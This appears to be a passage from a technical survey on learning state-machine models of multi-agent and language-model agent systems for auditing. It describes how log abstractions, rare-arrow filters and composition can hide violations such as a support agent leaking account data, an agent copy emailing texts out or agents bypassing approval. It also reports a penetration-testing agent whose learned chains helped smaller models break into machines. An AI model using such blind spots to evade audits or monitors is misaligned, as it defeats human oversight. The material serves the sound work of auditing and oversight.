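### Earlier compositional learners

CoalA belongs to a line of work in which each method assumes less about the system than the one before. *Learning Product Automata* (Moerman, 2017) covers the simplest case, in which every component receives every input and the tester sees a separate output from each component. Each test therefore answers a membership query for all the components at once, and a wrong output shows which component's model is wrong. There are no unknown answers or spurious counterexamples.

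Moerman ran one learner per output and compared this with running TTT on the whole machine. One test machine had a row of eight bits and a head that moved along the row and flipped the bit beneath it. The whole machine had 2,048 states, but a component that tracked one bit and the position of the head needed only 16. Learning the components separately took 3,289 membership queries, compared with 34,024 for the whole machine.

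Separate learning gave weaker results on models of real circuits, because their outputs depended more on one another. For one 41-state circuit, it more than doubled the number of membership queries, from 6,024 to 12,464, although the total number of inputs sent to the circuit still fell. At one stage in learning a 202-state circuit, the composition of the partly learned components had 58,128 states. Checking intermediate models with a method that must explore every state may therefore take far more work than checking the finished model.

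In 2023 two groups studied components that have their own actions. According to Henry and colleagues, Labbaf and others learned systems whose components share no actions, so each can be tested independently. Neele and Sammartino, in *Compositional Automata Learning of Synchronous Systems* (2023), allowed shared actions but required the alphabets as input. They introduced the adapter and the backtracking that CoalA uses, and CoalA added the orchestrator. In parallel work from 2025, Samadi and others also handle shared actions, but they assume that the system gives a special output whenever two components are not ready to act together. An organisation could build such a signal into its agents' handovers, for example as an error message, to give auditors more information than a refusal alone. All these methods test the system from outside, whereas *Componentwise Automata Learning for System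 Integration* (2025) gives the learner direct access to the components.

### Systems in which timing matters

Whether an agent can act often depends on how long it has waited. An approval may expire after an hour, or a publisher may hold each text for five minutes before putting it online. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) extends Neele and Sammartino's method to systems with timing constraints like these. The extended method still requires knowing the number of components and their alphabets.

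Each component is a state machine with one clock that resets to zero whenever the component acts. Each transition has an action and a time window, for instance "publish, if more than five minutes have passed". Projections have to preserve the waiting times. If the drafter drafts, the publisher publishes two minutes later, and a "send" follows three minutes after that, the drafter's projection has a five-minute gap between "draft" and "send".

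Since time is continuous, no learner could test every possible delay. Chen and colleagues assume that all time windows begin and end at whole numbers. A component then responds the same way to a delay of 2.4 as to one of 2.7, so one test covers every delay strictly between 2 and 3. Whole-number delays need separate tests. Unlike in the untimed case, when the adapter uses confirmed behaviour from other components, it must also find delays that suit all of them at once.

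The evaluation used 240 randomly generated systems and a limit of 300 seconds per run. Separate learning solved 213 of them. Two methods that learn a single automaton for the whole system solved 175 and 89. Chen and colleagues implemented both methods themselves because no public implementations existed. Nearly all of the advantage over the stronger whole-system method came from the 60 largest systems, of which separate learning solved 46 and the whole-system method solved 12. On the other 180, they solved 167 and 163. Even the largest systems were small compared with those in the CoalA experiments, with three or four components of two or three states each.

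The learner often blamed a refusal on the wrong component and had to backtrack. This happened in 112 of the 213 successful runs, up to 11 times in a single run. On the 85 systems that all three methods solved, separate learning needed an average of 14 equivalence queries, compared with 28 and 34 for the two whole-system methods. It needed an average of 368 membership queries, compared with 435 and 215.

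Chen and colleagues also adapted six case studies from the literature and from verification tools, including one with nine components based on AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars. Separate learning solved all six within 600 seconds, while one whole-system method solved two and the other solved one. But separate learning was slower on Fischer's protocol, a standard example in which processes use timing to avoid entering a critical section together. It took 470 seconds, while the whole-system methods took 4 and 66 seconds.

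The timed method is not guaranteed to terminate, because unknown answers and spurious counterexamples might in principle keep it refining and backtracking forever. If it does terminate, the composition of the learned components has exactly the timed behaviour of the system. An auditor therefore cannot tell from an unfinished run whether more time would help.

### Obstacles for language-model agents

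The systems in the CoalA and timed experiments were state machines that the researchers already had, and a program with access to those machines answered the queries. Systems of language-model agents differ from this setup in several ways.

The adapter's central step is to attribute a refusal to the agent under examination because the other agents have done their parts before. This inference is unreliable when agents behave randomly, since an agent that did its part once may not do it again. Suppose a test needs ten steps from other agents and each step succeeds 95% of the time. All ten succeed in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so about 40% of tests fail even if the agent under examination can do its part.

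The auditor can reduce these false refusals by repeating each test up to 14 times and recording a refusal only when every attempt fails. If the runs are independent, the chance of one or more false refusals in 2,454 queries is then below 1%. This would take at most about 34,000 tests, still far fewer than L* needs. However, the calculation covers only failures by the other agents, and 14 repetitions will usually miss actions that the agent under examination rarely performs.

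A false refusal can do lasting damage, because CoalA treats answers to membership queries as final. It saves copies of its tables only for refusals from equivalence queries, and the orchestrator never separates actions once it has put them in the same alphabet. Suppose the news page has produced "draft, send, draft, publish", and during an equivalence check "draft, send, publish, draft" fails because the drafter stalls. The two traces have the same projections on both agents. From this one stall, the orchestrator would infer that the order of "draft" and "publish" matters and put them in one alphabet, recreating the needless link from the earlier example.

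Alphabet size is another limit. Henry and colleagues report that current learning algorithms do not scale beyond a few hundred input and output symbols. The random systems in the CoalA experiments had at most 58 actions, based on how they were generated. With so few symbols for the texts that language-model agents exchange, it is hard to avoid using one symbol for messages that the agents respond to differently. For example, if "send" covers both short and long texts and the publisher refuses long ones, the same trace will be possible on one run and refused on another. The learner will then receive contradictory answers that look like randomness.

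Every query also has to start from the same state. For a protocol implementation, this means a restart. But an agent that keeps notes, files or a record of past conversations carries information from one test to the next, so its behavior may change over the course of the queries. The auditor must restore all of this data before each test, along with any outside service that the agents have changed. This is feasible in a sandboxed copy, but rarely in a system that is serving customers.

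Finally, because testers can only approximate equivalence queries, they cannot easily guarantee shortest counterexamples either. A tester would have to rule out every shorter trace, and with 58 actions there are more than 11 million traces of length four, although the tester can skip those that begin with a refused trace. Chen and colleagues suggest random testing with a statistical guarantee instead. If the model and the system agree on about 300 randomly drawn traces, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of traces drawn in the same way. The guarantee depends on how the traces are drawn, so if an agent behaves differently only after a rare sequence of messages that the random tests almost never produce, the model can pass and still be wrong about the behaviour that the audit was meant to find.

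## Learning agent models from recorded logs

Auditors often cannot run tests. The owner may not allow them on a live service, or the system may have changed since the run under investigation. The auditor then has only a log, which does not contain the refusals that CoalA and related methods need to rule out wrong models.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no method can learn every finite-state behaviour from possible traces alone. Cho and colleagues cite this theorem as the basic limit on learning from agents' logs. It holds even though the learner receives possible traces indefinitely and eventually sees every one. The learner proposes a model after each trace, and succeeds if, from some point on, it always proposes the same correct model.

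An agent whose only action is "draft" shows why this is still too hard. The number of texts it can write per run may be limited to any positive whole number, or it may have no limit. If a learner could identify the right answer in every case, then given only runs with one draft, it would eventually have to propose a limit of one, because that could be the truth. Once runs with two drafts were added, it would eventually have to propose a limit of two, and so on. Continuing this way gives the learner runs of every length, so the correct answer is "no limit", but the learner changes its proposal infinitely often and never settles on an answer.

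A learner that proposed "no limit" from the start would do no better. It would be wrong about every agent that has a limit, and no further trace could correct it, because a model that allows too much never conflicts with a log.

### Models that allow too much and models that repeat the log

Most methods for learning from logs start with a *prefix tree*, a state machine with a separate state for each distinct sequence of events that begins a recorded run. The tree allows only the recorded runs. The learner then merges states that appear equivalent. Each merge makes the machine smaller and may let it produce traces that are not in the log. Without examples of refused traces, the learner needs another criterion for when to stop merging.

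Cho and colleagues compared several methods on their twelve public datasets, which include runs of coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents. They learned a machine from 80% of the runs in each dataset and replayed the other 20% on it. A machine's *fitness* is the average share of a run's steps that it can follow.

Two of the methods, EDSM and RPNI, normally use refused traces. Without them, EDSM merged everything into a single state that allows any sequence of actions, so its model had perfect fitness but was uninformative. RPNI merged very little and hit its two-minute time limit on most datasets. Its state machines were close to copies of the log, and some followed only about half of the steps in new runs.

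| Dataset | RPNI: states / fitness | Alergia: states / fitness | Cho and colleagues: states / fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 59,510 / 0.646 | 35 / 0.999 | 25 / 0.999 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 382 / 1.000 | 149 / 1.000 | 25 / 1.000 |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 63,897 / 0.491 | 75 / 0.999 | 43 / 1.000 |
| Who_and_When (failures of agent teams) | 971 / 0.984 | 12 / 1.000 | 9 / 1.000 |

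The two methods on the right get around Gold's theorem by assuming more about the agent. Cho and colleagues assume that only the last action matters, so they merge all states that the same action leads to. The resulting machine has a start state and one state per action, with arrows showing which action directly followed which in the log. Only finitely many such machines exist for a fixed alphabet of actions, so a learner that always proposes the smallest one that fits the log can change its proposal only finitely many times.

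The drawback is that the machine's state records only the last action. Suppose a newsroom's log contains the runs "draft, check, format, send" and "draft, format, revise, check, format, send". In both runs, the text was checked before it was sent. But "format" directly followed "draft" in the second run, and "send" directly followed "format" in both, so the machine also allows "draft, format, send". An auditor who trusted the machine would report a fault that no run shows. If the auditor used it to monitor later runs, it would raise no alarm when an unchecked text was sent.

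Cho and colleagues tested how often their machines accept altered runs. On the eight real datasets with usable success labels, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of runs whose steps had been shuffled. They rejected fewer of the runs that lacked just one step, between 61% and 98% depending on the dataset. This last test matters most for an audit, because skipping a required approval removes one step from a run.

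Alergia instead relies on frequencies. It merges two states unless the actions that follow them occur at clearly different rates. In the standard form of the test, if the learner has visited the states n₁ and n₂ times, it keeps them apart when the share of some next action differs by more than

√(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where ε is a setting that the user chooses. With the value that Cho and colleagues used, 0.005, two states with 20 visits each stay apart only if the shares differ by more than 77 percentage points. With 2,000 visits each, a difference of 8 points is enough. Alergia can thus keep more of an agent's memory than last-action merging, but in a small log it will merge situations in which the agent behaves quite differently.

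Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs their method needs. If the true machine has r arrows and each appears in at least a share p of independent runs, then ln(r/δ)/p runs reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, with 51 arrows and p = 1%, 693 runs give 95% confidence. If one of the arrows is a violation that occurs in one run in 10,000, the formula gives about 69,300 runs.

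### Agent Miner

For Who_and_When, the dataset of agent teams, Cho and colleagues build one machine for the whole team. *Agent Miner* (Tour, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2023) first divides the log by agent. Its method comes from process mining, which reconstructs business processes from the event records of IT systems, so its agents are mostly employees. Each event in the log needs a time, an action, an agent and a case, such as the patient the event relates to.

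Their example is an invented health service. Doctor 1 checks a patient, analyses the results and prescribes treatment. Doctor 2 does a blood test and an X-ray, and doctor 3 supervises physiotherapy, swimming and yoga. Doctor 1 then checks the patient again.

Agent Miner first cuts each case into stints, which are runs of events by one agent uninterrupted by any other agent. Doctor 1's opening stint is "check, analyse, prescribe". It then writes an interaction log that lists only the agent responsible for each stint, here "doctor 1, doctor 2, doctor 3, doctor 1". A conventional discovery algorithm uses this log to build an *interaction net*, which describes who can take over from whom.

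The algorithm next collects each agent's stints in a separate log and builds an *agent net* from that log, again by recording which action directly followed which. Finally, it replaces each agent in the interaction net with that agent's net. This produces a single Petri net for the whole system, in which a token entering an agent's part represents the start of a stint.

This combination differs from the composition used so far. A stint is only a piece of a projection, so an agent net does not record what the agent remembers from one stint to the next. Each event also belongs to only one agent, so Agent Miner has no shared actions. On the news page, the auditor would have to assign "send" to the drafter alone.

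Suppose the auditor treats a whole run of the news page as one case, and the log contains "draft, send, draft, publish, send, publish". The drafter's stints are "draft, send, draft" and "send", so its agent net can begin with either action and stop after either. This makes a stint of "draft" alone possible. The full net therefore allows "draft, publish, draft, publish", in which the publisher publishes two texts that the drafter has not sent. The drafter's whole projection, "draft, send, draft, send", shows that the drafter sends each text before writing another.

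Treating each text as a separate case avoids this error. Every case is then "draft, send, publish", and Agent Miner recovers that order exactly. But the resulting net doesn't show how many texts can wait at once, because it doesn't relate texts to each other.

With the algorithms that Tour and colleagues chose, every combined net is also *sound*, meaning that any run of the net can reach its end. This is useful for simulation, but an auditor can't use the net to look for deadlocks, because it never gets stuck even if the real agents do.

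### How well Agent Miner's nets fit

Tour and colleagues measured *recall*, which is high if a net can replay most of the log, and *precision*, which is high if the net allows little behavior that is not in the log. In the health example, they built nets from the records of 32 patients using Agent Miner and Inductive Miner, a standard algorithm that builds one net for the whole process. Both methods were set to reach a recall of 1.0. Agent Miner's net had 155 nodes and arcs and a precision of 0.37, while Inductive Miner's had 175 nodes and arcs and a precision of 0.16. When tested on the records of all 1,024 patients, Agent Miner's net still had a recall of 1.0, with a precision of 0.43.

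They then used nine public datasets from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge, an annual process-mining competition. To keep the computation manageable, they filtered out infrequent traces, much more heavily for four of the datasets. They ran each algorithm with ten settings. The table compares the most precise nets that Inductive Miner and Agent Miner found, with Agent Miner using Inductive Miner for its interaction net.

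| Dataset | Inductive Miner: size | recall | precision | Agent Miner: size | recall | precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 592 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 466 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 2012 | 454 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 333 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 2013 | 105 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 2014 | 335 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 231 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 2015 | 199 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 122 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 2017 | 241 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 597 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
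| 2018 | 350 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 535 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2019 | 375 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 191 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 2020 | 220 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Agent Miner's net was smaller on seven datasets and had higher recall on five, but it was more precise on only one. In tests across all the settings, though, Inductive Miner's nets were significantly smaller on all nine datasets and had significantly better recall on six. When the nets had to reproduce the agent as well as the action, Agent Miner had significantly better recall on seven datasets. Tour and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of net are of comparable quality, which seems fair for the system as a whole.

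These figures don't show whether an agent net is right about its agent, which is the main question for an audit. Tour and colleagues scored the combined nets against the same selection of events they had built them from, and a plain prefix tree would score perfectly on that test. They had no independent description of any employee to check the agent nets against. They also assumed that the datasets came from systems of interacting agents.

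### Deciding who the agents are

The competition logs name individual employees, and Tour and colleagues grouped these into types before running Agent Miner. For each employee they drew the graph of which action directly followed which. If A and B are the sets of arrows in two such graphs, the distance between the employees is

1 − max(|A ∩ B| / |A|, |A ∩ B| / |B|).

The distance is zero whenever one graph contains the other. This makes sense for two people with the same job, one of whom has handled fewer kinds of case, but it is risky for an auditor. Suppose one copy of a drafting agent does everything the other copies do, but sometimes also emails a text to an outside address. Its graph contains theirs, so the distance is zero and the grouping will tend to put them together. The shared model then allows every copy to email texts out, and the auditor can't tell from the model which copy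 sent them.

A measure that also counts the arrows the graphs don't share would show the difference. If the ordinary copies have four arrows and the leaking copy has the same four plus two more, the graphs have 4 of 6 arrows in common, so the distance is 1 − 4/6, or one third.

*Applying Organizational Mining to Discover Agent Systems from Event Data* points out that the quality of what Agent Miner discovers depends on the quality of these agent types. As a remedy, it proposes organisational mining, which *OrgMining 2.0* (2020) describes as using event logs to find the groups in which an organisation's staff actually work. This is most useful when names and job titles in the log don't match what people do. *Agent System Event Data* proposes a data format that records business processes as interactions of agents from the start. If a log of software agents identifies each running copy, an auditor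 can learn a model of each copy before deciding which copies to treat as the same.

### Turning free text into actions

For language-model agents, all these methods also need an *abstraction*, a rule that assigns each message, command or document a symbol from the alphabet. Applying different abstractions to the same log can lead an auditor to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a bank's support agent must verify a customer's identity before it reveals anything about the account. The log contains three runs. One abstraction uses a single symbol for all messages to customers, while the other uses one symbol for messages with account data and another for general messages.

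| What happened | With one symbol for messages | With two symbols for messages |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the account, asks for a date of birth, verifies it and states the balance | lookup, message, verify, message | lookup, general, verify, account data |
| The agent looks up the account and gives the opening hours | lookup, message | lookup, general |
| The agent looks up the account and states the balance | lookup, message | lookup, account data |

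The third run breaks the rule. With two symbols, the learned machine shows the violation as an arrow from "lookup" to "account data". With one symbol, the second and third runs are identical. The machine then allows a message before verification, which is correct because the agent has to ask for the date of birth. As a result, the machine doesn't show the violation, even though the log contains it and the learner worked correctly.

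The learner's settings can also hide the violation. Cho and colleagues remove one-off digressions by deleting any arrow that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. In the two-symbol version, the arrow from "lookup" to "account data" occurs once and "lookup" has another way out, so the filter would delete the only evidence of the violation. An auditor looking for rare misconduct should turn the filter off.

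Cho and colleagues' abstraction resembles the one-symbol version. If a step calls a tool, its symbol is usually the tool's name. Otherwise the symbol comes from an action tag or a command or, if there is neither, only from who produced the message and its content type. A polite greeting and a false promise to a customer therefore get the same symbol. For SWE-agent, they sorted 175 different commands into seven categories before adding the message type.

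An auditor who already has a rule to check can choose symbols that express it. Making the alphabet as fine as possible doesn't work, because each symbol then occurs less often. If every text had its own symbol, the learner would only repeat the log.

### ATLAS

When the auditor does not know in advance which distinctions matter, a language model can propose them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do this in ATLAS for an agent that runs *penetration tests*, authorised attempts to break into a computer to find its weaknesses.

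The abstraction has three stages. A language model first reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's commands and for the computer's responses. A response category combines how useful the response is with what it concerns, for example "exploitable" with "file". The model then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it rereads each run and gives every step a pair of labels, one for the command and one for the response. Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain.

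Lopez-Miguel and colleagues collected 20 runs of at most 20 steps each on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. In one scenario, the agent could use a faulty setting to run any command as administrator. The learned chain suggests that once the agent had discovered this, it took control at the next step only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. Such a habit is hard to see in a single run. But the estimate is rough. If each of the 20 runs reached that point once, 30% means six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.

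To test whether the chains contained useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to help two smaller language models, Ministral 8B and Ministral 14B, attack the same machines. Each small model made five attempts per machine with each kind of help, for a total of 60 attempts.

| Help from the learned chain | Successes out of 60, Ministral 8B | Successes out of 60, Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
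| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common steps leading to success | 1 | 7 |
| Strategy of two or three steps | 5 | 7 |
| Longer written guide | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion at a time, following the chain | 17 | 23 |

The last method worked best, probably because small models lose track of where they are in a long plan. However, each state of a chain combines a command with the machine's response, so the chain describes the agent and its target together. The small models may have improved mainly because the chain showed them how to get into these particular machines. The experiment does not test whether the chain would predict new runs of the original agent, which an auditor would need to know.

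Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention a variant of Alergia for systems with inputs and outputs, which they would use to model the environment. An auditor could instead model the agent alone by treating the computer's responses as inputs and the agent's commands as outputs.

The abstraction also needs checking, because the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, carried out the attacks and labelled them, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how often its labels were right. An auditor could have people label a sample of steps and compare their labels with the model's. Simplifying the chain afterwards can also remove important details. In one case, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced a chain from 41 states to 7 by merging groups of states that led back to one another. One of the merged groups mostly represented exploration but also included a file that the agent had to read to succeed.

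### What a model learned from these logs describes

An auditor who learns a model from an agent's log wants to know whether it will stay valid when the owner replaces the underlying language model. Cho and colleagues examined this with tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had done the same tasks with the same tools. A single machine built from all their runs had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs. Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure of the behaviour depends more on the *harness*, the program that supplies the tools and prompts, than on the language model.

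The figure of 1.000 is weak evidence for this. Merging states never removes a recorded run, so a machine built from the runs of all four models is almost bound to fit all four. Building the machine from one model's runs and replaying another's is more informative, and gave an average fitness of 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the telecoms company. So the models did use largely the same sequences of tools, although an average this high could still hide a few steps that only one of them would ever take.

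The number of states is not evidence of similar behaviour either, because the method always produces one more state than there are symbols. The same airline log gives 6 states with an alphabet of 5 symbols and 18 states with an alphabet of 17. Agents that share a structure may still differ in how good or careful they were. On tau2-bench, machines built from successful runs and from failed runs also had identical structures and differed only in how often each arrow occurred.

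Those frequencies depended more on the language model. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to predict failure from features of the learned machines, including how predictable each step was. They measured the chance that a classifier gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For the airline, this chance averaged 0.926 when training and test runs came from the same language model, and 0.773 when they came from different ones. For the telecoms company, it fell only from 0.956 to 0.905.

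A model learned this way therefore describes a language model working in a particular harness on particular tasks. The model learned from the airline log also includes the customer's messages and the tools' replies, so it describes the conversation, not just the agent. An auditor who wants a model of the agent alone has to treat the customer and the tools as separate agents and project out their actions.

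After a change of language model, the old machine is a reasonable first guess at which tools the agent will call and in what order, but the auditor needs new runs to estimate the probabilities. If the owner changes the tools or prompts, even the first guess may be wrong. Cho and colleagues did not test this directly, because every tau2-bench comparison changed only the language model. Running one language model on the same tasks in several harnesses would show how much of the structure comes from the tools and prompts.

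## Why different agent models can explain the same system

The composition of a set of agent models can match a system exactly even though some of the models are wrong. This can happen even when the product condition holds, the alphabets are correct and every query gets an exact answer. An auditor who tests only the whole system sees each agent together with its partners, and the partners may never allow some of the behavior the agent is capable of.

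### A payment limit that no test reaches

Suppose a purchasing agent and a payment agent settle a company's bills. They share two actions, "small payment" for amounts up to 500 euros and "large payment" for anything more. Each action requires both agents, since the purchasing agent submits the bill and the payment agent transfers the money. The company has told the payment agent never to make a large payment, but the purchasing agent has never submitted a bill over 500 euros. An auditor wants to know whether the payment agent would keep to its limit if it received one.

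No test of the whole system can show whether the payment agent would pay a large bill. Every trace with a large payment fails because the purchasing agent does not take part, whatever the payment agent would have done. The composition is the same whether the payment agent's model refuses large bills or pays them, so an equivalence query returns yes for both models.

Henry and colleagues give the smallest possible case. Two machines have the same single action in their alphabets, but only the second can ever perform it. Together they do nothing, and that would not change if a copy of the first machine replaced the second.

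If the auditor knows neither agent in advance, there are four possibilities, since each agent may or may not be willing to make large payments. The tests rule out only the case in which both are willing. The remaining three explanations have very different consequences for a company that plans to change its purchasing agent. With ten such actions, each of which an agent either always or never permits, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets of models would fit the same system.

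The explanation CoalA returns depends on what its learners assume along the way. Suppose each learner first assumes that its agent can make a large payment. Both learners then receive the system's refusal, as they did for the first "send" on the news page, so both models forbid large payments. A later trace corrected the mistake on the news page, but no such trace exists here. Henry and colleagues prove that CoalA eventually repairs every spurious refusal, but they count a refusal as spurious only if some run of the system contains the agent's part of the trace. The payment agent's model therefore keeps a limit that the real agent may not have.

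Projecting the system's traces onto the payment agent gives the same misleading model, which makes only small payments. The proof of Mukund's lemma shows that every valid model of an agent contains the projection onto that agent. The projection is therefore the smallest valid model, and an auditor cannot conclude that the agent would refuse an action just because the projection lacks it.

### A slow agent can hide what a fast one would do

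Timing can hide behaviour even when every action appears in the log. In an example by Chen and colleagues, two components share one action, which the system can perform only after waiting more than five time units. The second component could act sooner, for instance after 3.5 units and again 3.5 units later, but the first component prevents this. The learned model of the second component wrongly excludes these shorter waits, yet the composition still has exactly the right timed behaviour, so no system test can expose the error.

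The missing short waits in the timed example are easier to overlook than the missing large payments. An auditor can tell from a log with no large payments that nobody has tried one, but the shared action may occur thousands of times in the timed example with only the short waits missing. If the owner replaced the slow component with a faster one that did the same job, the real system could start acting after 3.5 units, although the old model of the other component rules this out.

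### The number of agents

System tests do not determine the number of agents, either. Henry and colleagues show this with a system of two machines, one with actions a, b and c and the other with b and d. The system refuses d as a first action but allows it after a and b, so the learner has to put d in an alphabet with either a or b. The two options lead to different final answers.

| The learner first connects d with | Final alphabets | Components |
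|---|---|---|
| b | {a, b, c} and {b, d} | 2 |
| a | {a, b, c}, {a, d} and {b, d} | 3 |
| a | {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} | 2 |

All three decompositions reproduce the system's traces, but only the first has the original alphabets. The last has the right number of components but connects a with d unnecessarily, so an auditor who knows how many agents the owner deployed can't confirm a decomposition by counting its components. The count can also be wrong, as it was for the cloud system.

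CoalA also groups some actions to make learning faster. It looks for sets of actions that constrain one another and builds its alphabets around them. It sometimes merges two components so that their shared actions become local and its learners don't have to coordinate. These changes don't alter the system's traces, but the resulting components may not correspond to separate programs.

A single agent can also appear as several components, because a component is a group of actions that constrain one another, and an agent can make choices about unrelated actions. Suppose the drafter on the news page also keeps the editor's calendar, and its bookings never affect its drafting. No counterexample would make CoalA connect the two kinds of action, so it would return one component for drafting and another for the calendar, although one program does both.

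### Which components are agents

To decide which components make choices, an auditor needs a definition of an agent that does not depend on how the learner grouped the actions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose one in *Discovering Agents*, where an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In one of their examples, a mouse on an icy floor goes left or right in search of cheese. It counts as an agent because it would behave differently if the floor were more slippery or the cheese were usually somewhere else.

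On the news page, an auditor could make the page reject texts over 500 words and make this change observable to the other components. If the drafter then starts writing shorter texts, it has adapted to the new consequences of its actions. An inbox that still passes on texts of any length has not adapted, even though a decomposition may include a state machine for it. The unnecessary component that CoalA can find on the news page, which only counts drafts and publications, would not adapt either.

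The test requires the auditor to intervene in the system, because a log of normal operation does not show what a component would do if its actions had other consequences. The agent must also be able to find out about the change. If nobody tells a language-model drafter about the new word limit and it never sees a rejection, it has no reason to change its drafts, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that it is not an agent. Even a successful test shows only that the component adapts, not how it would respond to changes the auditor has not tried.

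### What the learned models still get right

An individual model may be wrong, but Chen and colleagues prove that, for any group of agents, the learned models and the real agents can produce exactly the same traces of actions that involve only agents in the group.

If no agent outside the group takes part in any of a trace's actions, each outside agent's projection of the trace is empty. Any agent can do nothing, so the whole system can produce the trace exactly when the group can. The same is true of the learned models. Since the system and the composition of all the models have the same traces, either both the real group and the learned group can produce the trace or neither can. The argument does not depend on timing, so it also applies to CoalA's models if CoalA has found the correct alphabets.

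Suppose the company adds a third agent that has to approve each bill before the payment agent pays it. The approving agent takes part in "approve" but not in the payments. An auditor can check whether the purchasing and payment agents' models together can produce "small payment" as a first action. This trace contains no action by the approving agent, so the guarantee covers it. If the models allow the trace, the two agents can bypass approval.

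The guarantee covers a group's behaviour only up to its first action with an outsider, so it becomes weaker as the group becomes smaller. For the whole system, it covers every trace. For the payment agent alone, it covers only the empty trace, because each of that agent's actions also needs another agent. The auditor can rely on the drafter's model when it shows that the drafter cannot write two texts before its first "send", but not yet on what the model shows after that.

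The reasoning behind CoalA's adapter extends the guarantee. An agent's model is correct for any trace whose shared actions the agent's partners can match in some run of the system. The partners can match those actions both in the real system and in their learned models, so if the agent and its model differed on the trace, the system and the composition of the learned models would differ too. In a timed system, the partners must also be able to match the waiting times.

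This guarantee covers many questions about how the system currently operates. The publisher can match one "send", so the drafter's model correctly shows that the drafter cannot do "draft, send, draft, draft". In the original payment system, the auditor can rely on the payment agent's model to show whether that agent accepts a tenth small payment in a row, because the purchasing agent can submit one. But the guarantee does not cover whether the payment agent would respect its limit, how it would treat a kind of request that no partner makes, or what it would do if a partner acted sooner. The guarantee also covers only which traces are possible, not how often they occur.

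In practice, all this holds only if the trials used in place of the equivalence query have not missed any difference between the system and the composition.

### Testing each agent directly

The simplest way to check the payment limit is to take the payment agent out of the system and send it a bill for 600 euros. An auditor with this kind of access to every agent can learn each one separately, without an adapter or unknown answers caused by other agents.

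In *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)*, Fujinami, Waga and colleagues (2025) study this for companies that build a system from suppliers' parts, as carmakers do. The company can't see inside the parts, but it can test each one before installing it. Suppliers often build in more functions than the new system needs, so learning a complete model of every part wastes effort. Fujinami and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that skips behaviour the other parts can never trigger.

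Their components work differently from the agents described so far. The components share a clock, and at every tick each one sends the others input signals that depend on its current state. Some inputs may therefore be impossible when a component is in a given state, because no combination of the other components' states would produce them.

The algorithm keeps a separate L* table for each component. Before adding tests, it composes the current models to find which combinations of states the system can reach. From these combinations, it determines which inputs each component could receive in each of its states, and it tests only those. It checks for equivalence on the whole system, because checking a single component would force it to also learn functions that the system doesn't use. If the whole system gives an unexpected output, the algorithm looks for the component that produced it and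 corrects that component's model.

To test this, Fujinami and colleagues generated networks in which a central component exchanges signals with three or seven others. They gave each component a second, independent machine that the system never uses. They ran each method on ten networks of each size, with a one-hour limit, and rigorously checked every finished model against the real system. The table gives the average number of states and queries.

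| Network | What the method learns | States | Output queries | Correct / incorrect / timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and three others | the system as a whole | about 3,200 | 238,000 | 1 / 9 / 0 |
| | every component in full | 540 | 37,000 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| | only behaviour the system can trigger | 37.4 | 2,200 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Centre and seven others | the system as a whole | none finished | none finished | 0 / 0 / 10 |
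| | every component in full | about 1,200 | 535,000 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| | only behaviour the system can trigger | 73.5 | 101,000 | 4 / 0 / 6 |

On the smaller networks, skipping unused behaviour cut the number of queries by a factor of about 17. Most of this reduction came from the unused machines. On similar networks without them, the number of queries fell only from 2,600 to 2,000.

The algorithm timed out on the larger networks because working out which combined states the system can reach took too long. A version that needs less computation considers which signals a component can ever send, but not when. It finished correctly on all ten larger networks, with about 215,000 queries. Another shortcut, stopping the search for reachable states early, gave incorrect models for nine of the ten smaller networks.

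The nine incorrect models of whole systems also matter for audits, because an auditor of a deployed system doesn't have the rigorous check that showed they were wrong. Fujinami and colleagues approximated equivalence queries with random inputs, and all nine models had passed these tests.

Fujinami and colleagues note that the largest networks their algorithm has learned have only dozens of states. The number of possible inputs to a component also grows exponentially with the number of its incoming connections. Both limits would be severe for agents that exchange text.

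### What an auditor loses by skipping unused behaviour

One of Fujinami and colleagues' test systems controls a light using a brightness sensor and a motion sensor. Both sensors send their readings through a message broker, a program that passes messages on. The communication protocol has several delivery modes. The brightness sensor always uses one and the motion sensor always uses another, but the broker can handle both modes for either sensor. The algorithm can therefore leave out how the broker would respond if the brightness sensor used the other mode.

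The omission is harmless to a company that wants to install this exact system. But if an engineer later fits a brightness sensor that uses the other mode, the broker will enter states that its model lacks. An auditor who expects such changes needs the model to include the part the algorithm skipped.

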